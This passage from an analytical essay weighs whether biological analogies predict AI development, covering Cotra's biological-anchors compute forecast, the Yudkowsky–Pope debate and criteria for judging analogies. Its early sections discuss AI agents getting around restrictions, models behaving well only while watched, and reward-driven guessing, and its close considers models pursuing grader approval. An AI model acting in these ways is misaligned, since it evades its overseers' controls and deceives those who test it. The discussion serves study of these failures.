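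Scoring can also explain some hallucination. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a quarter of a point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 20%. If developers changed the scoring this way and saw no fewer confident guesses, they would have reason to look for another cause.

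Neither fault is evidence for the evolution argument. Yudkowsky and Soares fitted the squirrel analogy to behaviour that was already well known, and that behaviour can be explained without biology.

### Changes that came together

Even a complete list of incidents would not show what caused them. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more capable, developers relied more on reinforcement learning, and agents got longer tasks and more access to real computers. Companies and outside investigators also began to look harder for misbehaviour. If a company runs ten times as many agents as before and catches twice as large a share of their misbehaviour, it will record 20 times as many incidents even if its models behave as they used to.

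The lesson depends on which of these changes caused the incidents. If greater ability caused them, they should get worse as models improve, as Soares expects. If reinforcement learning on gradeable tasks caused them, developers could reduce them by changing what they reward, without giving up the ability. If agents misbehave mainly because they now have the opportunity, tighter restrictions would help regardless of the models' goals. Epoch AI has the same difficulty explaining the faster progress, because longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months.

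Running older models in the same environment would help a little in telling inclination apart from skill. If a 2024 model tried to get around the same restrictions and failed, the inclination was there before the skill. If it never tried, it might have lacked either the inclination or the skill to find a way. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a model may behave well only while it expects someone to be watching.

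Companies have evidence that could narrow this down. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes METR's proposal that companies investigate serious incidents to find out which motives drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them. Investigators could test checkpoints saved throughout a training run in the same situation to see when the misbehaviour began. They could then retrain from the checkpoint just before that point with a different reward and see whether the misbehaviour still appeared.

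## Forecasts of training compute from brains and evolution

Some researchers have also used biology to predict when AI will match people. The most detailed attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters call training computation "compute" and measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs of the time used about 10^23 FLOP.

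Cotra first used figures from biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. She then estimated how soon developers would have that much compute. The second step doesn't involve biology, so the two estimates need to be scored separately.

### The anchors

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, and she allowed 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

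10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

This is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. But AlphaStar trained for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and the language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. Since machines seemed to learn much less efficiently than children, Cotra multiplied the total by 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She also reasoned that if a run not much bigger than AlphaStar's could produce transformative AI, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore assigned less probability to such small runs, which raised the median from 10^27 to 10^28.

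The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time, that each had about the computing power of a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second), and that this went on for 10^16 seconds. The total is 10^41 FLOP.

Three neural network anchors receive most of the probability. All three are based on a network that does 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-speed thought, ten times the estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 weights. They differ in the horizon, which is how long the network must act before its trainers can tell whether a change to its weights helped. The horizon may be a second for predicting text and years for learning to run a company. A typical medium horizon is about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, so one training example takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The median total of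 3 × 10^34 FLOP therefore corresponds to about 10^14 examples.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the horizon of years, but assumes only as many trained parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
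| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. The three anchors that require the least compute have 35% of the weight between them and the medium-horizon anchor has the next 30%, so the overall median falls close to the medium-horizon figure. Retellings often give different figures for the anchors. For example, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander puts the evolution anchor at 10^45, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

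### From compute to a date

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending then to double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years.

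Together, these trends implied about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. According to Epoch AI, Cotra chose 2050 as the median because a round number would not suggest too much precision. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

A short calculation comes close to the original date. Halving prices every 2.5 years multiplies the available compute by 1.32 a year, doubling spending every two years multiplies it by 1.41, and better algorithms add a factor of about 1.3, for combined growth of about 2.4 times a year. Going from 10^23 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP is an increase of 11.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 30 years at that rate.

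### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of dialogues that begins with one with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky objected that AI will not use computation in the way brains do, so the amount a brain uses does not show how much an AI system needs. Similarly, the energy a pigeon burns in flight would have been a poor guide to when people would build aeroplanes. He also expected researchers to find a better method long before they could afford the amounts of computation in Cotra's table, so he thought AI would arrive sooner.

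Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method is useful for setting limits on the date.

The evolution anchor is the easiest to defend as an upper limit. If natural selection used 10^41 FLOP of neural computation to produce human brains, a search that is at least as efficient should not need more. But this limit may be too low, because Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals. She acknowledged that this might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

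### How the forecast did

Alexander scored the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison by John Crox with data from Epoch AI. The comparison concerns effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it.

| Growth per year | Implied by Cotra's trends | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | about 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
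| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | about 2.4 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander writes that effective compute was expected to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. This looks like a mistake, because he gives the same figure for the actual growth in compute alone, and multiplying Cotra's trends gives a lower one. The growth forecast was wrong with either figure.

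Algorithms account for the largest part of the error. They improved 2.3 times as fast each year as Cotra expected, while compute grew 1.9 times as fast. The comparison overstates the error in her compute forecast, because she expected the slower growth to begin only after a rapid rise up to 2025. Alexander says she came close on spending and prices. She did not account for training runs getting longer.

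Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test than they would on transformative AI. This made her forecast less accurate, since even the unadjusted figure was far below the actual rate of 3.0 times a year. Alexander argues that the measured rate was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while there was much more room to improve at the frontier.

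Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that many past algorithmic improvements helped more in larger training runs, so a test that needs little compute would miss much of their benefit. Algorithmic progress might also slow if compute stopped growing.

The table below shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and holds each growth rate constant over time, which is simpler than Cotra's model.

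| Anchor | Year reached at 2.4 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2048 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2050 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2059 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2067 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, the lowest and highest compute anchors give dates only 12 years apart, although they differ by a factor of ten trillion. Crox got a similar date, 2030, by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model.

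Cotra still did better than many forecasters who came after her. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which developers had passed by 2023. Hadshar put the group's median answers into Cotra's model and got a date of around 2090. The group was closer on algorithmic progress, with a halving time of 1.6 years, although their question covered only image classification.

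Cotra's model also had no term for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson added one in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Alexander wrote in February 2026 that this effect had barely begun, so it explains little of the error up to then.

### The rebuttal

A rebuttal to Alexander defends Yudkowsky's objection. It compares Cotra's method to estimating the number of car dealerships in a country by multiplying several rough guesses. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two, some errors cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But the method works only if every guess has some connection to the thing it describes. On this view, Cotra should have realized from the evolution anchor that her method had gone wrong, because the computation done by individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved.

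Alexander answers such criticism by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon one hardly changes the date. The rebuttal's reply is that absurd extremes cast doubt on whatever produced the middle, as they would in an economist's growth forecast that allowed for the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other. This is a good argument against trusting the anchors, but it doesn't show that the medium one is wrong. Nor does it change the finding that the measured error came from the growth rates.

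The rebuttal is less convincing when it presents reasoning models as the kind of new method that Yudkowsky predicted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the standard estimate, that algorithms improve threefold a year, comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. The first reasoning model came out in 2024, so reasoning models cannot explain why Cotra's figure was already too low. Yudkowsky was probably right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, but so far the main reason is that existing methods improved faster than she expected.

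### Whether the anchors are any good

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander later drew attention to a weakness in the anchors by quoting a comment by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

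The biological anchors are supposed to describe training with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 20 years of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 billion, so the same estimate cannot be right for both 2000 and 2020. The biology behind an estimate does not show which year it fits. Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, 1.3 times a year, made the problem look much smaller because the difference over 20 years is only about 190-fold.

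The anchors are also hard to prove wrong. They run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, each with a wide range around it, so the true requirement is likely to fall near one of them whether or not biology is a good guide. By the calculation above, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, yet world economic growth is far below the 30% a year that Cotra associated with transformative AI. This counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor, which she already thought unlikely. The next few years will test the short-horizon anchor in the same way.

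Such tests depend on converting today's compute into its 2020 equivalent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. If that rate also applied at the frontier, effective compute after two years would be 28 to 400 times higher than the usual estimate implies.

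A better test would use animals whose abilities AI can already match. Researchers could choose skills of bees, mice and monkeys, train networks with 2020 algorithms until they performed as well, and divide the training compute by each animal's lifetime brain computation. Extending the ratio to humans would be reasonable if it were similar for all three animals, but the lifetime anchor would be worthless if it varied a millionfold. Cotra made a rough check of this kind on the genome anchor. She calculated that, if the anchor were right, about $2.25 million of compute should have been enough to train a network that could learn new video games as people do. Nobody had trained such a network, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

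The horizon needs a separate test because it accounts for most of the difference between the neural network anchors. Cotra's horizon describes the examples a model needs in training, and she allowed that skills learned on short examples might carry over to long tasks. Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people hours but haven't transformed the world. If those abilities came mostly from predicting the next token, however, they would support the short-horizon anchor. Developers could test whether short examples are enough by training copies of one model with equal compute on tasks of different lengths, then comparing how well the copies handle projects that last for weeks.

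## What separates analogies that predict from those that mislead

Yudkowsky objected to the biological anchors on the grounds that AI will not use computation the way brains do, so a figure for one is a poor guide to the other. Philosophers of science have long asked the more general question of when one similarity between two things is a reason to expect another. Many of their examples come from the history of physics, where the answers are already known.

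### How philosophers and psychologists judge analogies

In an argument from analogy, we notice that two things are alike in some known respects and conclude that a further feature of one is probably shared by the other. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that counting shared properties fails because nobody has a principled way to decide what counts as one property, and because the person making the argument chooses which ones to list.

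Some similarities are also irrelevant to the prediction. If swan A is the same colour as swan B, and B is the same colour as C, then A is the same colour as C. The same rule holds for lines of the same length, but that similarity gives no reason to think that such lines gather in groups, as swans of the same colour do.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The two things must share observable properties, those properties must be causally connected to the predicted feature, and the things must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a fluid. They later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, because an engine can turn some of it into motion. By Hesse's standard, the analogy then became unacceptable. This seems too strict, because a difference matters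 only to the predictions that depend on it, and the analogy still works for heat spreading along a metal bar, where none of it turns into motion.

Requiring a known cause is also too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Metal points attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he could not explain how the twelve properties were connected to the attraction to metal points. He also called for an experiment rather than rely on the list.

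*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) argues that a good analogy carries over relations between things, not their individual features. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, for example, does not imply that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. Not all relations carry over, either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only "more massive" carries over to the nucleus and the electron. This is because mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a connected system with force, distance and motion, in which changing one changes the others.

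A close match in structure can still mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so the lakes are more like Mars today. But cold makes life harder, so the lakes are a better argument for life on ancient Mars, even though it resembles them less. Before counting a difference against an analogy, we have to know whether it makes the predicted result more or less likely.

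People are also bad at finding structural similarities. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment with people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park*. They had to make a persuasive comparison for a new situation that had the same underlying structure as one in a film. When the two situations also looked alike on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with only 30% when they didn't. Artificial networks have "neurons" and "learn", so brains and children come to mind easily, whether or not they are the best comparison.

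Under the philosopher Paul Bartha's approach, which he summarizes in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), the person making the argument must state what connects the known similarities to the predicted feature in the familiar case. There must also be no known obstacle to the same connection in the new case.

Joseph Priestley's reasoning about electricity in 1769 meets both requirements. He suggested that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, as gravity does, because a charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical force on anything inside it, just as a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravitational pull inside. For gravity, a short proof connects the inverse-square law to the absence of pull. Two narrow cones drawn in opposite directions from a point inside the shell each take in a patch of it. If the shell is twice as far away in one direction, that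 cone takes in four times as much of it, but each piece pulls only a quarter as hard, so the two pulls cancel. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to gravity, and charges turned out to obey the same law.

Not every analogy has to predict. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. Darwin thought the comparison with breeding made natural selection probable only to a very slight degree, but enough to justify checking whether it explained the facts. The comparison with human evolution does at least as much for AI alignment, because it shows that an optimization process can produce a system with goals of its own, though not how often this happens.

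### Whether to drop the example of evolution

Pope proposes that if we understand the mechanism behind a biological outcome, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we should not use the outcome to forecast AI, even as an illustration.

To explain the rule, Pope imagines engineers who worry that their cars will explode because cars from a company called EVO-Inc. did. They investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used live landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this. If they responded by putting armour between the driver and the wheels, it would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire. Pope thinks the human jump in ability is similar because it came from culture getting around a bottleneck that AI training does not have.

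In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most reasoning from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that people use to estimate what will happen in a new one. He also argues that we would surely worry less about AI if we learned that civilization had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He concludes that the history that did happen should therefore make us worry more.

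The test is valid, but it shows less than it seems to, because an observation can be very weak evidence even when the opposite observation would have been decisive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that powerful optimization processes generally produce sudden jumps in ability, and that such a tendency would have made the human jump certain. If the jump had only a 10% chance without the tendency, learning of it should raise that 30% to 81%. If culture made the jump 90% likely even without the tendency, learning of it should raise the 30% only to 32%. A slow human history would have ruled out the tendency in either case.

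Pope's rule covers the extreme case, in which a known mechanism fully explains the outcome. People apply the same rule elsewhere without controversy. For example, a builder whose last house was late because of a flood does not allow extra months for the next one if it is on a hill. Most reference classes remain useful because we seldom know the causes of past cases so exactly.

Pope applied the rule too early. An investigator can see a landmine on a wheel, but as Kulveit argued, nobody understands why humans pulled so far ahead of other animals. The rule works better for human goals, because it is well established that our ancestors had no concept of fitness to want, while language models do have a concept of graders. People's failure to pursue fitness is therefore weak evidence about whether models will pursue reward.

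### Choosing an analogy to fit a conclusion

Another complaint about AI analogies is that people choose them for the picture they create. An AI system might be like a baby chimpanzee that is raised with love and tears its owner's face off when it grows up, or it might be like a golden retriever. Mentioning only the chimpanzee suggests a conclusion without giving a reason for it.

A defender of the chimpanzee analogy can answer that golden retrievers are the more selective choice, since people have domesticated only a tiny share of species. But nobody has bred chimpanzees for good behaviour on any scale, while developers constantly select for it in their models. This argument is more useful than either analogy because it identifies a difference that matters. A fair comparison would cover every species that people have tried to breed for temperament, including failures such as Belyaev's otters.

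In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, two characters draw opposite lessons from the same facts. Doomimir, the pessimist, points to selective breeding that went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

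Simplicia, the optimist, accepts this but thinks a careful breeder could have seen it coming. A hen can outproduce its neighbours by laying more eggs or by bullying them so that they lay fewer, and selection rewarded both. Simplicia adds that evolution selected only for how many copies of a gene survived, whereas developers can specify billions of correct outputs, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. Doomimir replies that a model trained to seem good to people will of course seem good to them.

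Simplicia's explanation of the hens is the most useful part of the exchange because it yields a prediction about AI. If developers put several agents in a shared workspace and reward each one for doing better than the others, the agents should learn to obstruct one another. If developers reward the group's total output instead, the obstruction should stop. A game theorist would predict the same thing without knowing about the hens, so a correct prediction would be only weak evidence that breeding is a good guide to AI training.

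The evolution analogy may also predict things about training other than disaster, and its defenders can list several parallels. A moderate mutation rate works best, as does a moderate learning rate. Species lose features that a new environment no longer rewards, and networks forget old tasks. Ordinary bacteria often outcompete antibiotic-resistant ones when there are no antibiotics, and networks trained to withstand hostile inputs are often worse on normal ones.

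Machine learning researchers already knew all of this, and the parallels become less reliable in the details. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which helps even when the model's complexity stays the same. For example, it helps when a computer uses small random batches of noisy data to fit a straight line, which has only two adjustable numbers, because smaller steps average out the noise. This contradicts a defense someone could make of the analogy, that the learning rate should fall because a network becomes more complex as it learns, and complex organisms have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA.

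### A checklist

These theories and disputes suggest four things to do before trusting an analogy:

- Name the mechanism that the two cases share, precisely enough that a researcher could remove it and see whether the outcome disappears.
- List the known differences, and say whether each makes the predicted outcome more or less likely.
- Find a prediction that rival analogies, and ordinary knowledge of training, do not make.
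- Write the prediction down before anyone knows the result.

The verdicts "held", "failed" and "untested" apply to predictions after someone has looked for the evidence. The checklist is for people who have to decide how much weight to give an analogy before then.

The analogy between RNA and neural networks, which predicted that networks would favour simple functions, does well. Both systems share a mechanism in which a short set of fixed rules turns a huge number of inputs into far fewer outputs. The analogy also passes the removal test, since the preference for simple outputs disappeared when Dingle and colleagues removed the simple rules.

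The differences between RNA and neural networks did not all affect the prediction that training favours simple functions in the same way. RNA has four letters and a weight can take any value, but this hardly matters, because the argument depends only on how often each output occurs. Some types of neuron make complex functions more likely, which counts against the prediction. The most important difference was that gradient descent follows a slope, while the RNA result describes random sequences. Nobody could tell from the biology whether following a slope would favour simple functions, complex ones or neither, so researchers had to train networks and count how often each function appeared.

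According to a rival argument, the tiger's orange coat is typical, and anything that selection does not check can take almost any form. If so, networks that fit their training images should produce each possible set of answers to new images about equally often. Instead, some sets of answers were much more common than others. However, information theory predicts the same bias without any biology. The result also only partly meets the requirement to commit in advance, because only the frequencies of these sets of answers were unknown beforehand.

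The comparison with people who learn a second language late does much worse. Researchers disagree about what causes the outcome it starts from, and one proposed cause, a change in the ageing brain, has no counterpart in an ordinary network.

People tend to find a late language harder to learn and to retain their first, but nearly all the known differences between people and networks make this pattern less likely in a network. A network's weights remain free to change, which should make a late language easier to learn and an early one easier to forget. Researchers usually reset the learning rate when they start on new data, which has the same effect. A model that switches from German to English also stops seeing German, while most people who learn a second language keep using their first. Someone who had listed these differences beforehand would have predicted that models would learn the new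 language well and forget the old one, as they did in the experiments by Constantinescu and colleagues.

In other respects this was a good test. The human pattern was documented long before the experiment, and ordinary knowledge of training suggested the opposite result, since networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones. The failure was also informative, because the models became more like people once the researchers made important weights harder to change.

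### Whether the checklist was fitted to the results

Anyone can draw up a checklist that separates known successes from known failures. The results for RNA and second languages came before this checklist, so its agreement with them is almost no evidence that it can predict new results.

The checklist works less well for early damage to vision. The usual explanation for critical periods was chemical and could not apply to networks, so someone using the checklist in 2017 would have thought early blurring unlikely to do networks lasting harm, but it did. Kittens and networks may share a different mechanism, but nobody had identified it in advance. Franklin's prediction about lightning would have scored badly for a similar reason. A low score means that the analogy gives little reason to believe the prediction, which may still be true.

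The philosopher John Norton objects more generally that criteria for judging analogies always leave gaps that people must fill with their own judgement. He thinks each analogy depends on facts about its own subject. For example, Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains from points of light beyond the edge of its sunlit part. His inference worked because light and shadow behave the same way there as on Earth. Bartha agrees that no set of criteria amounts to a logic, but thinks criteria can still guide an argument between an advocate and a moderately sceptical critic.

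The checklist's largest weakness is that "mechanism" can be defined too loosely. If it means many small changes that improve a score, it covers evolution, dog breeding, childhood and hedge trimming. It helps to require a mechanism that researchers can remove, because even if people choose a flattering description after they know the results, that description doesn't affect what happens when the mechanism is removed.

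The checklist needs a test on predictions whose results nobody knows yet. Two people could separately score 40 of them before researchers run the experiments. The checklist would be worth using if 15 of the 20 highest-scoring predictions held and only six of the 20 lowest-scoring ones did, but not if the two groups did equally well or the scorers mostly disagreed.

One of the 40 predictions could come from Pope's explanation of human goals, which implies that a model whose pretraining text never mentioned graders will not learn to pursue their approval. The model might still work out from its rewards alone that something is grading it, which makes this prediction less certain. The original evolution argument implies that even a model with ordinary pretraining text will not pursue its grader's approval for its own sake.
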